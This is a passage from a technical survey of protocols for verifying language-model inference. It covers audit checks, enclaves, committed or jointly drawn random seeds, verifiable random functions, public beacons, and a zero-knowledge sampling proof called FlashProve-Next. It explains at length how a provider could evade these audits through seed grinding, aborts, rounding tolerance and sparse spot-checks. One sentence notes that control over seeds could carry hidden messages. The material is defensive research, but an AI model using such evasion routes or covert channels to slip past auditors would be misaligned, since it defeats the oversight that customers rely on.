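Attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens, still runs in 16-bit floating point. The verifier recomputes it and compares the result with the committed value after rounding both to 8 bits. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with more than 1,000 tokens of context, over 99.8% of values were at most one step apart, and the largest differences were 8 and 9 steps. The audit therefore has to allow some differences of that size to avoid rejecting honest providers. A provider might use this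 allowance to push a near tie towards the token it prefers, and the documentation doesn't report how much it could change the output this way.

The verifier checks the sampling step last. It obtains the logits from the committed activations at the end of the network, applies the declared decoding policy and the committed randomness, and checks that they produce the token in the response. A hidden logit bias that changed the token would cause a mismatch. If the provider declared the bias in its configuration, the replay would pass, but the customer could see the bias. The audit is designed to fail if a response depends on a setting that the verifier does not support.

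These checks cover only the positions that the customer opens. If a provider changes one word in a 1,000-token response, a customer who opens ten random positions has a 1% chance of finding the change. But a customer who reads the response and suspects a biased shoe recommendation can open the position where the brand appears.

CCSD reports that recording the trace adds 12% to 14% overhead during generation. This excludes the overhead of computing the commitment and finishing the receipt, which LambdaClass describes as larger. The current prototype does this work before the server moves on, although the developers think it could run in the background. The provider also needs memory to keep the trace and bandwidth to reveal parts of it. *IMMACULATE*, which commits to much less, requires storing about 1 kilobyte per token.

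Auditing a CommitLLM response takes little compute. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary CPU, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a full audit of a 500-token response would take about five seconds. EigenAI's verifiers need the same kind of graphics processor as the operator and have to generate the whole response again, but they check every step exactly, including attention.

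### What trusted hardware adds

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that keeps a running program out of reach of the machine's owner. The chip can sign a hash of the program it has loaded, a process called attestation. A customer can compare this hash with that of published code to confirm which sampler the provider runs, without a replay or access to the weights.

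Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from enclaves, extends this to the weights. Its Modelwrap tool downloads an exact version of an open model and combines the hashes of its parts in a tree to produce one short hash for the whole model. The enclave receives that hash when it starts. Anyone can run the tool to confirm that the hash belongs to the right model.

Attestation normally covers the code, but the operator may supply the settings later. If the attested sampler takes a logit bias as an input, the hash is the same whether the bias is 0 or 2. The settings therefore have to be part of the measured program, or the enclave has to sign them with each response.

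Attestation does not prevent seed grinding if the machine's owner supplies the seed. If the enclave draws its own seed, the owner cannot choose it directly, but may still be able to restart the enclave and discard unwanted responses. Encrypting each response so that only the customer can read it makes this much harder, because the owner cannot tell which responses to discard, except perhaps by their length.

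Trust also shifts from the provider to the chip maker. The customer has to believe that its signing keys are safe and that nobody can break into the enclave. Alves and colleagues assume enclave integrity, and their threat model includes attackers who watch or disturb an enclave while it runs.

EigenAI uses enclaves mainly for privacy. Verifiers have to read the prompt to rerun it, so the system splits the decryption key among several parties, who release their shares only to an enclave that attests that it is running the approved software. The prompt is less well protected from the operator. Alves and colleagues list the operator among the parties that never see unencrypted text, but an operator has to process the prompt to run the model, and their design makes attestation of that first run optional.

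### The seed's origin

A valid receipt shows which seed the sampler used, but whoever picked the seed may have tried many others first. In EigenAI the customer picks the seed and signs it into the request, which prevents seed grinding by the operator but not by the customer. Suppose someone with money on a prediction market submits the question to a model that would rule in their favour 20% of the time. If they try ten seeds, they have an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable ruling, and they can publish only that ruling with its genuine receipt. Greedy decoding would remove the seed, but the customer could still try different wordings of the question.

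CommitLLM's receipt fixes the sampling randomness only when the provider issues the receipt. Before then, a provider that wants to promote one of two equally likely shoe brands can try different seeds until the response names that brand, which takes two attempts on average. It can abandon each failed attempt as soon as the wrong brand appears, so the extra computation is small. A later audit would still pass at every token position.

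## Random seeds that the provider cannot choose

A provider that chooses the random seed can run the model many times in private and send only the output it likes. If the model gives an answer a probability of 5%, that answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 60. Every try is a correct run of the advertised model with the advertised settings, so the provider will still pass a shared-seed replay and hold a valid receipt. To prevent this seed grinding, a protocol has to take the choice of seed away from the provider.

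### How far grinding can move the output

Developers openly use the same procedure under the name best-of-n sampling. The model writes $n$ responses and a scoring program keeps the best one. If $p$ is the model's ordinary distribution and $q_n$ the distribution of the response that survives, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,p) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To see why, sort all possible responses from least to most preferred and lay their probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, as in an inverse-CDF draw. An honest draw picks a number $u$ evenly from this interval and returns the response found there. Keeping the best of $n$ responses amounts to drawing $n$ numbers and using the largest. The largest is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$, where an honest draw has a density of 1. The divergence between the two is

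$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The customer sees the response but not $u$. Many values of $u$ lead to the same response, and merging them cannot increase the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though much of the earlier literature had treated it as exact. For a choice between two equally likely shoe brands, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many seeds the provider tries.

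The table shows both values for a provider that wants the 5% answer and does not care what it sends otherwise.

| Tries | Chance of the 5% answer | True divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.29 | 2.05 |
| 60 | 95% | 2.67 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.00 | 5.91 |

The bound grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so strong steering takes many tries. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family of related bounds, and in the limiting case no response can become more than $n$ times as likely. Making a one-in-a-million response appear half the time therefore takes at least 500,000 tries, while a logit bias of 13.8 can do it in one try. However, a provider rarely needs to produce a response that unlikely.

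Grinding takes much less computation if the provider can pick a new seed partway through a response. Suppose it wants ten particular choices, each with a probability of one half. With one seed for the whole response, this takes 1,024 tries on average. With a fresh seed before each choice, it takes an average of two tries per choice, or 20 in total, and each try covers only part of the response. Beirami and colleagues similarly report that choosing block by block generally reaches a comparable trade-off with a tenth as many samples. A protocol should therefore fix one seed per response and compute the random numbers for every position from it. Solberg's Sable does this by hashing the seed together with the token's position.

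A provider that can freely choose seeds could also use that choice to send hidden messages, so Rinberg and colleagues assume trusted randomness and a limited, auditable number of retries.

### The closest existing design

Searches of arXiv found no paper that uses a joint coin flip, a verifiable random function or a public beacon to draw a language model's tokens. Sable comes closest. The customer sends a nonce, a random value meant to be used once, and the seed is

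$$r = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{nonce},\ \text{weight commitment},\ \mathrm{Hash}(\text{prompt}),\ \text{decoding policy})$$

The provider controls none of these once the request arrives, so it has one seed and no alternatives. (Sable can also prove several of a customer's prompts as a batch with a seed that depends on their order. The customer should fix that order, because four prompts have 24 possible orders and thus 24 possible seeds.)

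However, the customer can compute the seed before sending anything. Because Sable is meant for models with public weights, a customer can run the model locally with different nonces and submit only the one that gives the answer they want. This does no harm if the customer is the only reader, but anyone else who relies on the proof faces the same problem as with EigenAI's customer-chosen seeds.

The four protocols below are built from known cryptographic components. Each determines the seed, but a verifier still has to check, by replay or proof, that the tokens follow from it.

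### A seed committed in advance

The simplest protocol needs only commitments.

1. Before any request arrives, the provider draws a list of secret seeds for one customer. It publishes a hash of each seed, mixed with a random string (a salt) so that nobody can find the seed by guessing.
2. The customer numbers its requests.
3. The provider answers request 1 with seed 1, request 2 with seed 2, and so on.
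4. After each response, the provider reveals the seed and its salt, and the customer checks them against the published hash.

The numbering is essential because a provider that may use any of 20 unused seeds has 20 chances to get the output it wants. A single list shared by all customers is hardly better, because the provider can insert invented requests to use up the seeds it doesn't want.

The provider can also grind before it commits if it can guess the request. If an auditor opens every monthly test with the same prompt, the provider has a month to look for a good first seed. The customer can't predict the seeds unless the provider leaks them. If it does, the customer can search for a wording of the prompt that gives the desired answer with the next seed on the list.

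### A coin flip between provider and customer

If the customer contributes randomness to the seed, the provider gains nothing by trying seeds in advance to find one it likes (grinding). *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how two people who distrust each other can produce a random result together. Its example is a newly divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car.

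Bob chooses a number $n$ that is the product of two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice secretly picks a number $x$ and sends Bob the remainder of $x^2$ after division by $n$. That remainder has four square roots modulo $n$. The Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the Jacobi symbol of $x$. Alice then reveals $x$, and the coin is heads if Bob guessed right.

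With $n$ = 21 and $x$ = 2, Alice sends 4. The square roots of 4 are 2 and 19, with the sign −1, and 5 and 16, with the sign +1. Bob cannot know which one Alice started from. Alice cannot switch from 2 to 5 after hearing the guess, because anyone who knows both can factor $n$: their difference, 3, divides 21. For large enough numbers, factoring is infeasible. (Blum's had 160 digits, which is no longer enough.)

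A hash commitment can replace the number theory when the parties need a whole seed:

1. The provider picks a random 256-bit number and sends the customer a commitment to it.
2. The customer sends the request along with a random 256-bit number of its own.
3. The provider hashes both numbers and the request to get the seed, and generates the response.
4. The provider sends the response and reveals its number. The customer checks the commitment and recomputes the seed.

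The seed is unpredictable if either party chose its number at random. The order of the messages matters, because a provider that saw the customer's number first could try many numbers of its own to get a seed it wanted. A similar problem could arise in *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on many parties' machines. It hashes all the participants' commitments into a public seed, which selects the positions to audit rather than the tokens to output. If participants can see one another's commitments as they arrive, the last one to commit could keep changing its commitment slightly until the audit misses its errors.

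The provider still learns the seed before the customer does, so it can look at the response and stop the exchange if it dislikes the response. In Blum's protocol, too, either party might dislike the result and pretend that a message never arrived, so Blum has the parties sign their messages and lets a judge force them to finish.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties cannot remove this advantage by exchanging more messages. If they always agree on the coin when both are honest, and the protocol has $r$ rounds, then at least one of them can shift the other's result by

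$$\frac{1}{8r+2}$$

or more, simply by quitting at the right moment. That is 10 percentage points for one round and about 0.1 for 100 rounds. Cleve also describes a protocol that reveals many coins one by one and takes the majority, so that quitting rarely changes the outcome. But the possible bias falls only with the square root of the number of rounds, and all those rounds produce a single bit. This would be far too slow for a chatbot.

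Cleve's theorem assumes that the honest party must end up with a coin flip result even if the other party quits. A customer can instead treat a missing response as a failure and count the failures.

### A verifiable random function

The provider could compute the seed from a secret key and the request using an ordinary pseudorandom function, but the customer would have to trust the result. If the provider published the key to prove it, everyone could predict later seeds. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) solves this problem with a function whose owner can prove one output without making the others predictable. The owner publishes a public key, which commits them to the whole function. Even if they choose the key dishonestly, only one output per input has a valid proof.

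In *RFC 9381*, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues specify versions of verifiable random functions for practical use. In the elliptic-curve version, the secret key is a number $x$, and the public key is $Y = xB$, where $B$ is a fixed point on the curve. To evaluate an input, the key's owner hashes it to another point $H$, computes $\Gamma = xH$, and hashes $\Gamma$ to get the output. The proof takes about 80 bytes and contains $\Gamma$ and evidence that the same $x$ produced both $Y$ and $\Gamma$.

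A protocol for sampling could work like this:

1. The provider publishes its public key well before it accepts requests.
2. The customer sends a request with a fresh random nonce.
3. The provider applies the VRF to a hash of the request, the model's identifier, the decoding settings and the nonce. The output is the seed.
4. The provider sends the response and the proof. The customer verifies the proof and obtains the seed from it.

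This takes no more messages than an ordinary request. The provider has only one valid seed, so it cannot try many seeds and choose the output it prefers. The customer does not know the secret key, so it cannot compute the seed in advance, which it could do with Sable. The customer can still send the same question with 20 nonces and show only the best response, but the provider sees all 20 requests and can limit or disclose their number.

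Micali and colleagues mention that an owner might supply the public key together with the output, but here that would let a provider with 20 keys compute 20 seeds and use the one it preferred. The provider could also choose a key in advance that gives it good seeds for likely inputs. A random nonce makes the inputs unpredictable, but this helps only if the VRF's outputs stay unpredictable when the key's owner has chosen the key dishonestly. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the elliptic-curve version has this property if the verifier also checks the public key. The RSA version they specify guarantees a single output per input only if the key was generated properly, so it would be a poor choice here.

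If the provider controls anything else in the hash's input, it can still grind for a seed it prefers. For example, if the input includes a timestamp that the provider can set to any of 1,000 values, the provider can choose among 1,000 seeds. A hidden system prompt is just as risky, because adding a space to it changes the seed. The provider should therefore commit to such values before it sees the nonce.

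The VRF protects the provider and the customer from each other but does not protect outsiders if the two collude. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) stresses this weakness. Once the owner has published the key, every output is determined, so an owner working with whoever picks the input can search for an input that gives a favourable output. A provider and a customer who have bet on the same side of a prediction market could privately try thousands of nonces and publish the genuine proof for the one they prefer. They could also rig the coin flip by choosing both numbers together.

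### A public beacon

Outsiders need randomness that neither party can predict. A randomness beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals. NIST, the US standards agency, and the drand network both run one. A beacon could provide seeds in four steps:

1. The customer and provider register a hash of the request in a public log, together with the number of the next beacon round.
2. The beacon publishes the value for that round.
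3. The provider hashes this value with the registered request to get the seed, and generates the response.
4. Anyone who is allowed to see the request can recompute the seed.

The log prevents backdating. If the provider and the customer only signed each other's messages, they could wait for the beacon's value, search for a favorable wording, and sign it with an earlier time. The provider also must not be able to choose the beacon round, because a new value every 30 seconds would give it 20 tries in ten minutes.

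The parties could still register 20 wordings of a question before the round and later show only one. Yeoh and colleagues face the same problem in their protocol, where a client might start several runs in parallel and choose among the results. Their verifier sets a time and takes the first run posted after it. A prediction market could similarly fix the exact wording of its question and accept only the first request registered after the closing date.

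Whoever operates the beacon could still collude with one of the parties. Yeoh and colleagues point out that a user cannot be sure a value is fresh if everyone who runs the beacon is corrupt. They propose getting the randomness from a quantum computer instead. The hash of the latest block on a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits. A provider runs them and posts the measurements before a deadline. Honest measurements score near 1 on a statistical test, and classical guesses score about 0. Simulating the circuits on ordinary computers would take too long to meet the deadline. The verifier then combines the measurements with a second source of randomness.

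This gives outsiders stronger evidence than a beacon does, but checking the measurements is expensive. It might suit an occasional ruling with a lot of money at stake. Even an ordinary beacon is awkward for a chatbot, since if it publishes a value every 30 seconds, waiting for the next one would delay each response by 15 seconds on average.

### Aborts and retries

In all four protocols, the provider sees the response first and can withhold it. If a share $a$ of requests fails, an answer can become at most $1/(1-a)$ times as common among the completed responses as it should be. For example, if two shoe brands should each appear half the time, a 1% failure rate lets the provider raise one brand's share to at most 50.5%, and a 20% failure rate to at most 62.5%. To show the same brand every time, the provider would have to fail half of all requests.

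This limit works only if someone counts the failures. Solberg suggests that customers either count refusals for each prompt or send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. One customer will seldom see enough failures to judge, so an auditor would probably have to pool many customers' records.

Automatic retries can hide the failures from the user entirely. Suppose a customer's software repeats a failed request up to three times with a new nonce each time. The provider then has four tries, which raise the share of its preferred brand from 50% to 94%. The software should repeat the request with the original nonce, so that the VRF gives the same seed again without extra bookkeeping. In the other protocols, the retry has to keep the same committed seed, the same pair of random numbers or the same beacon round.

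An honest prover sometimes has to stop because Sable's integer arithmetic is undefined for inputs that push an intermediate value out of range. A customer with the public weights can confirm such a failure by running the computation, but has no similar way to check an error reported by a conventional server.

Rounding also leaves the provider some choice, because the same seed can produce different texts on a conventional server. A provider could rerun a request under different server loads and pick the text it prefers. This choice is limited because the runs diverge only where two tokens nearly tie, but removing it entirely requires exact arithmetic, as in Sable or EigenAI.

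### Streaming and early knowledge of the seed

Most chatbots stream the response, showing it while the model is still writing. Once the provider has sent the first tokens, it cannot switch to another response without a visible break. It can still look ahead before it sends anything. If the shoe brand appears after 40 tokens and the server generates 100 tokens per second, looking ahead takes 0.4 seconds, which a customer would hardly notice. Streaming therefore mainly protects choices that come late in a long response. If the connection drops, the provider should resume at the next position with the same seed, because a new seed would give it another try at the rest.

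In FlashProve-Next, the server sends a nonce at the start of the stream, but Song states that the design's guarantees don't cover grinding (trying many nonces and picking a favorable one).

The customer should not learn the seed before the request is final. Someone who has the model's weights and knows the seed can test different wordings before sending one, and testing 60 gives a 95% chance of finding one that produces an answer the model would normally give 5% of the time. Each request in a conversation also needs a new seed, because the customer learns the seed when checking the first response and could tailor the next message to it.

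A customer can gain this knowledge from a short seed even when the provider keeps it secret. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and compare the results with an unsalted commitment. With open weights, the customer could also test the values against the first few tokens of a response. Sable prevents such a search by using 256 bits for both the nonce and the seed. This protection is lost if the serving software cuts the seed to 32 bits before sampling.

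The verifier needs the seed after the response, but publishing it can compromise the customer's privacy. Goldberg and colleagues warn that anyone with a VRF proof and the public key can test guesses about the input, which here includes the prompt. Adding a secret random nonce to the input makes guessing infeasible. But if the customer also publishes the nonce so that anyone can check the response, others can easily guess a short or predictable prompt.

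## FlashProve-Next: a zero-knowledge proof of the sampling step

With an open model, a verifier can replay a response to check that its tokens follow from the seed. A customer of a closed model cannot do this, because they lack the weights, the seed and some of the text that the model read. The provider usually adds a hidden system prompt, and a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought that the customer never sees.

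Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next in November 2026 for these customers. The provider sends a zero-knowledge proof with a response, and anyone can check it on an ordinary CPU without learning the weights, the hidden prompt or the chain of thought. The proof shows that the provider holds a record of a computation that is consistent with its committed model and leads to this response. It also shows that less than a stated share of the computation fell outside the rounding tolerance, and that less than a stated share of the generated tokens broke the sampling rule. Both shares default to one half.

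### How earlier zero-knowledge systems treat sampling

The first proofs for language models focused on the forward pass. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the two main parts of zkLLM, a system that scaled to models with 13 billion parameters. Tlookup handles nonlinear functions with lookup tables, and zkAttn handles attention, including its softmax. That softmax weighs earlier tokens inside the network and is separate from the one that turns logits into token probabilities. zkGPT handles smaller models and proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. Solberg lists an exactly defined sampling step as one difference between Sable and both systems.

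The original FlashProve addresses a different problem, model substitution. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and offers proofs that a response came from the model the provider committed to. Solberg writes that FlashProve does not check sampling, while Song describes it as covering "greedy or fixed-seed decoding". Both could be right if the server can generate text from a fixed seed but the proof does not cover the sampling step.

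Sable proves the draw, but its proofs leak information about the weights. A closed provider therefore had to choose between hiding its weights and proving its sampling.

Song also objects that the earlier systems prove an integer version of the model, while providers serve a floating-point one. When the two versions pick different tokens, an honest provider cannot produce a proof. This failure leaks information because it depends on the hidden activations. If one response in a million failed, someone who sent about a million requests could learn something about the hidden computation. FlashProve-Next therefore needs a tolerance that never rejects an honest response.

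### Committing to the model and the sampler

Before accepting requests, the provider publishes `model_id`, a short value that commits it to the deployed weights, their number formats, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and a secret 256-bit key for the random numbers. A one-time setup proof shows that the commitment is well formed.

The server then generates text in its usual floating-point formats and records intermediate values. After the response ends, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment and the response determines which parts of the computation and which generated tokens the proof must check, so the provider cannot rewrite the response after learning what will be checked.

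The record contains no logits, so the proof recomputes them for each token it checks, using the committed output of the model's last layer and the committed weights. The recomputed logits would not include a hidden bias added by the provider, so a token chosen only because of that bias would fail the check.

### The sampling rule

Ordinary Gumbel-max sampling is expensive to prove. It needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary, and top-p normally requires sorting the tokens by probability. In an early version of the design, this took about 218 cells per vocabulary entry for each checked token. (A cell is one number that the prover has to commit to, and the cost of a proof grows with the number of cells.) For Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, that comes to 33 million cells to check one token of text. Song's replacement aims for 13 to 24 cells per entry, or 2 to 3.6 million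 in total. It works in five steps:

1. **Weights.** The sampler finds the highest logit $m$ among the allowed tokens. For each allowed token $v$ it computes $j = \lfloor 4096\,(m - z_v)/T \rfloor$ and looks up entry $j$ in a committed table of whole numbers. The entry is $2^{40}e^{-j/4096}$, rounded. Tokens that the output format forbids get a weight of 0.
2. **Top-p.** The sampler finds the largest threshold at which the tokens with at least that weight hold a share $p$ of the total weight. It keeps those tokens, which form the nucleus.
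3. **Buckets.** It divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 consecutive tokens and adds up the nucleus weights in each.
4. **Choice of bucket.** It adds one Gumbel random number to the logarithm of each bucket's weight and picks the bucket with the largest sum.
5. **Choice of token.** It makes an inverse-CDF draw among the nucleus tokens in that bucket.

The table reaches 0 at entry 116,405, so the sampler never picks a token less than about one two-trillionth as likely as the top one. This is a far smaller loss than in Sable. Finding the threshold requires no sorting. The result differs from ordinary top-p only when several tokens tie exactly at the threshold, because the rule keeps them all.

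This toy example uses a vocabulary of six tokens, a temperature of 1, and a top-p of 0.92. The buckets hold two tokens instead of 32, and the top weight is 1,000 instead of $2^{40}$.

| Token | Bucket | Logit | Weight | In the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1,000 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 368 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 0 | 135 | No |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | 607 | Yes |
| E | 3 | −1 | 50 | No |
| F | 3 | 0.5 | 223 | Yes |

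The weights add up to 2,383, and 92% of that is just over 2,192. A, D, B and F together hold 2,198, so the threshold is F's weight, 223. The buckets then have weights of 1,368, 607 and 223. Suppose the key yields the Gumbel numbers 0.4, 1.1 and −0.3:

| Bucket | Logarithm of weight | Gumbel number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.22 | 0.4 | 7.62 |
| 2 | 6.41 | 1.1 | 7.51 |
| 3 | 5.41 | −0.3 | 5.11 |

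The sampler selects bucket 1. If the random number for the last step is 0.8, the sampler looks for the token at 0.8 × 1,368 = 1,094. A covers the range up to 1,000 and B covers the rest, so the sampler returns B.

Together, the two draws give the right probabilities. Bucket 1 is selected with probability 1,368/2,198, and B is then selected with probability 368/1,368. The product is 368/2,198, or 16.7%, which is B's share of the nucleus. In Song's tests of 40,000 draws each, the rule's output was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary top-p sampling.

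The random numbers come from a pseudorandom function with the committed key. Its inputs identify the request, the position in the response and a group of 16 buckets. Qwen3's vocabulary fills 4,748 buckets, so each token requires 297 calls for the buckets and one for the last step, compared with about 9,500 for plain Gumbel-max sampling. The provider cannot switch keys between requests, because every proof opens the committed key internally. Customers never see the key or the random numbers, since they could use them to infer information about the logits from each response and predict later draws. The proof therefore replaces the seed disclosure used in protocols for open models.

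### Allowing for rounding without rejecting honest work

The logits that the proof recomputes differ slightly from those the server used. The design puts a limit on this difference by adding up the largest rounding error that each operation is supposed to make. Suppose no logit is off by more than $R$. If the server's top logit is too low by $R$ and another token's logit is too high by $R$, the gap between them shrinks by $2R$. The server's weight for any token therefore lies within a factor of $e^{\bar\delta}$ of the proof's weight in either direction, where

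$$\bar\delta \approx \frac{2R}{T} + \frac{1}{2048}$$

The small second term allows for rounding $j$ to a whole number. For every token, the proof computes the lowest and highest weight an honest server could have given it. These bounds determine which tokens were definitely in the server's nucleus and which might have been.

With $\bar\delta$ = 0.08, the toy vocabulary gives these bounds:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight | In the nucleus |
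|---|---|---|---|
| A | 923 | 1,000 | Surely |
| B | 340 | 399 | Surely |
| C | 125 | 147 | Possibly |
| D | 560 | 657 | Surely |
| E | 46 | 54 | No |
| F | 206 | 242 | Surely |

A token belongs to the nucleus if the tokens heavier than it hold less than 92% of the total weight. Four tokens are heavier than C. Their share is smallest, at 91.0%, when they have their lowest possible weights and C and E have their highest, so C could be in the nucleus. Their share could also be as high as 93.1%, which would put C outside it.

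The proof applies these bounds to the draw. Bucket 1 weighs between 1,263 and 1,399, so its sum is between 7.54 and 7.64. Bucket 2 definitely contains D and may contain C, so it weighs between 560 and 804, and its sum is between 7.43 and 7.79. Bucket 3's sum is at most 5.19, so only bucket 1 or bucket 2 could have won. In bucket 1, the random number 0.8 corresponds to a weight between 1,010 and 1,119, which is past the end of A's range, so only B is acceptable. By the same reasoning, only D is acceptable in bucket 2. The proof therefore accepts either B, which the exact rule picks, or D, and rejects the other four tokens.

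Song compares this with a simpler method, in which the prover supplies two secret cut-offs for the whole vocabulary, one for the tokens surely kept and one for those possibly kept. Each cut-off must satisfy a condition on the total weight above it, and sometimes no cut-off can. When every weight may be off by a factor of $e^{\bar\delta}$, no valid cut-off exists if top-p exceeds $e^{-2\bar\delta}$. At $\bar\delta$ = 0.01, an honest provider could not prove any response sampled with a top-p above 0.98.

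The simpler method also loses the boundary token from the "surely kept" set. In the toy example that token is F, so the minimum weight of bucket 3 would drop from 206 to 0. A minimum weight of 0 hardly limits which of the bucket's tokens the draw could have reached. In a simulation with 4,096 tokens, a top-p of 0.95 and logit errors of up to 0.1, the cut-offs let through an average of 676 tokens per step, compared with 2.6 for the bounds on individual tokens.

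The bounds on individual tokens also always have a solution, because they follow directly from the recomputed logits and the prover has nothing to choose. Checking them takes little computation. If the tokens were sorted by weight, the sure ones would come first, then the possible ones, then the rest. The prover identifies the token on each side of both boundaries between these groups. The proof tests those four tokens and places every other token by comparing it with them.

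### How much choice the tolerance leaves

A provider knows its own key, so it can work out which tokens the proof would accept at each position and pick the one it likes best. If $\pi_u$ is a token's proper probability and $\pi_b$ that of its whole bucket, the provider can produce the token with a probability of at most about

$$(1 + 2\bar\delta)\,\pi_u + \bar\delta\,\pi_b$$

The number format of the logits determines how much this allows. At temperature 1, Song estimates that $\bar\delta$ is 0.08 to 0.24 if the server computes logits in bf16, and about 0.0025 if it computes them in fp32. The table applies the formula to a shoe brand that should appear half the time, and to a rare word that shares a bucket with such a brand.

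| Token | Proper probability | Most the provider can reach, fp32 | Most the provider can reach, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe brand, with no other likely token in its bucket | 50% | 50.4% | 62% to 86% |
| Rare word in the same bucket as a 50% token | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% to 12% |

With bf16 logits, the tolerance could give the provider as much leeway as a logit bias of 1.8. With fp32 logits, the equivalent bias is about 0.015. FlashProve-Next therefore requires the server to compute logits and sample from them in fp32, even if the rest of the model runs at lower precision. Lower temperatures give the provider more leeway because $R$ is divided by $T$. At a temperature of 0.2, $\bar\delta$ rises to about 0.01.

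The second row also shows why Song does not use one inverse-CDF draw for the whole vocabulary, which would need only one random number. A single draw would put every token in the same bucket as the most likely one, and each token, however implausible, would gain an extra probability of about $\bar\delta$. Buckets of 32 limit that effect to a few neighbours.

The fp32 figures come from small models. Song has not measured the error bounds for models with around 70 billion parameters and notes that they may be looser.

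### Why 105 checks, and what they miss

The limits in the table hold only for the tokens that the proof checks. Checking every token would take too much computation, so the proof covers 105 generated tokens drawn at random, some possibly more than once. Three choices determine this number.

If at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule, each draw has at most a one-half chance of missing them all, and 105 draws miss with probability $2^{-105}$. But a provider that dislikes its draws can try again. Adding a new random salt to the commitment changes the hash, and with it the choice of tokens to check. Song allows for $2^{64}$ such attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. With $k$ draws this requires

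$$2^{64} \times 2^{-k} \le 2^{-40}$$

which gives $k$ = 104. Half of the permitted error goes to other ways in which the proof could fail, and this raises $k$ to 105. The general formula, for a threshold $\rho$, a number of attempts $Q$ and an error $\varepsilon$, is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(2Q/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-\rho)} \right\rceil$$

A threshold of 20% requires 327 draws, and a threshold of 10% requires 691. The proof also makes 105 draws from the computation on the input and 105 from the computation on the generated text, bringing the total to 315.

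An alternative mode needs fewer checks. When the response ends, the server sends the customer a hash of its record, and an outside party supplies the random seed for the checks only after that. The customer or an auditor must keep the hash so that the provider cannot swap the record later. Song allows for $2^{30}$ attempts and an error of $2^{-20}$ in this mode, so 51 draws from each group are enough.

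For violations below the threshold, the two modes differ a great deal. The table gives the chance that the draws miss every bad token.

| Share of generated tokens that break the rule | One attempt with 105 draws | 51 draws, outside seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (one word in 500) | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 20% | 7 in 100 billion | 1 in 90,000 |
| 50% | $2^{-105}$ | $2^{-51}$ |

In the first mode, a provider that changed 5% of the tokens would need about 220 attempts on average to find a salt that hides the changes. These attempts should take very little compute, because the provider can find out where the checks fall before it does the compute-heavy part of the proof. Hiding a single changed shoe brand would take hardly any effort. In the second mode, the provider gets only one attempt, and changing 5% of the tokens would usually leave it without a valid proof.

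Song openly accepts this. The thresholds target cheating that saves computation, such as sending requests to a smaller model, which affects nearly everything. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider that does all the computation and then changes a few tokens. This is sensible for a customer worried about cost-cutting, but it gives up most of the protection against steering.

The default threshold is even weaker for reasoning models because it counts hidden and visible tokens together. One response in the experiments had 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a visible answer of 10 tokens, so the answer was only 8% of the generated tokens. A provider could replace the whole answer with its own text, run the model honestly over the result, and stay below even a 10% threshold. A separate group of draws for the visible tokens would prevent this but require more checks.

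### Output constraints are exact

When a customer asks for JSON in a particular format, a compiler turns the customer's public schema into an automaton, a list of states with rules for moving between them as the text grows. The compiler removes every state that cannot lead to a complete valid output, so the model never reaches a dead end. At every generated token, the proof checks, with no threshold, that the current state allows the token and that the token leads to the right next state. The automaton may have at most 128 states, and a public rule excludes schemas with features that the design does not support.

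The proof must also show that the sampler used the right mask for each token drawn for checking, because the mask determines which tokens receive any weight. Running the automaton on all 151,936 vocabulary entries inside the proof would take a lot of computation. Instead, the prover commits to a list of zeros and ones for each checked token, with a one for each allowed entry. A hash then produces a random coefficient for each entry, and the proof checks that the coefficients of the entries the prover marked as allowed have the same sum as the coefficients of the entries the schema allows. The verifier can compute the second sum outside the proof, since the schema is public. If the prover's list differs from the schema's in even one place, the sums agree with a probability below $2^{-186}$. This check adds only about 8,000 cells for all the checked tokens together.

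A provider therefore cannot break the format even once, but it can replace just under half of the tokens with others that the format allows. If a form permits two shoe brands, the proof guarantees that the answer is one of them but gives little assurance that the provider didn't swap one for the other. The rule also uses ordinary step-by-step masking, so a proof can be valid even though the masking distorts how often each answer appears.

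The working version of FlashProve-Next proves that a response stopped at an end token or at the maximum length, but it rejects requests in which the customer supplies stop phrases.

### What the proofs cost

Song produced proofs for complete responses from two small models.

| Model | Draws | Graphics card | Total proving time | Proof size | Verification on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
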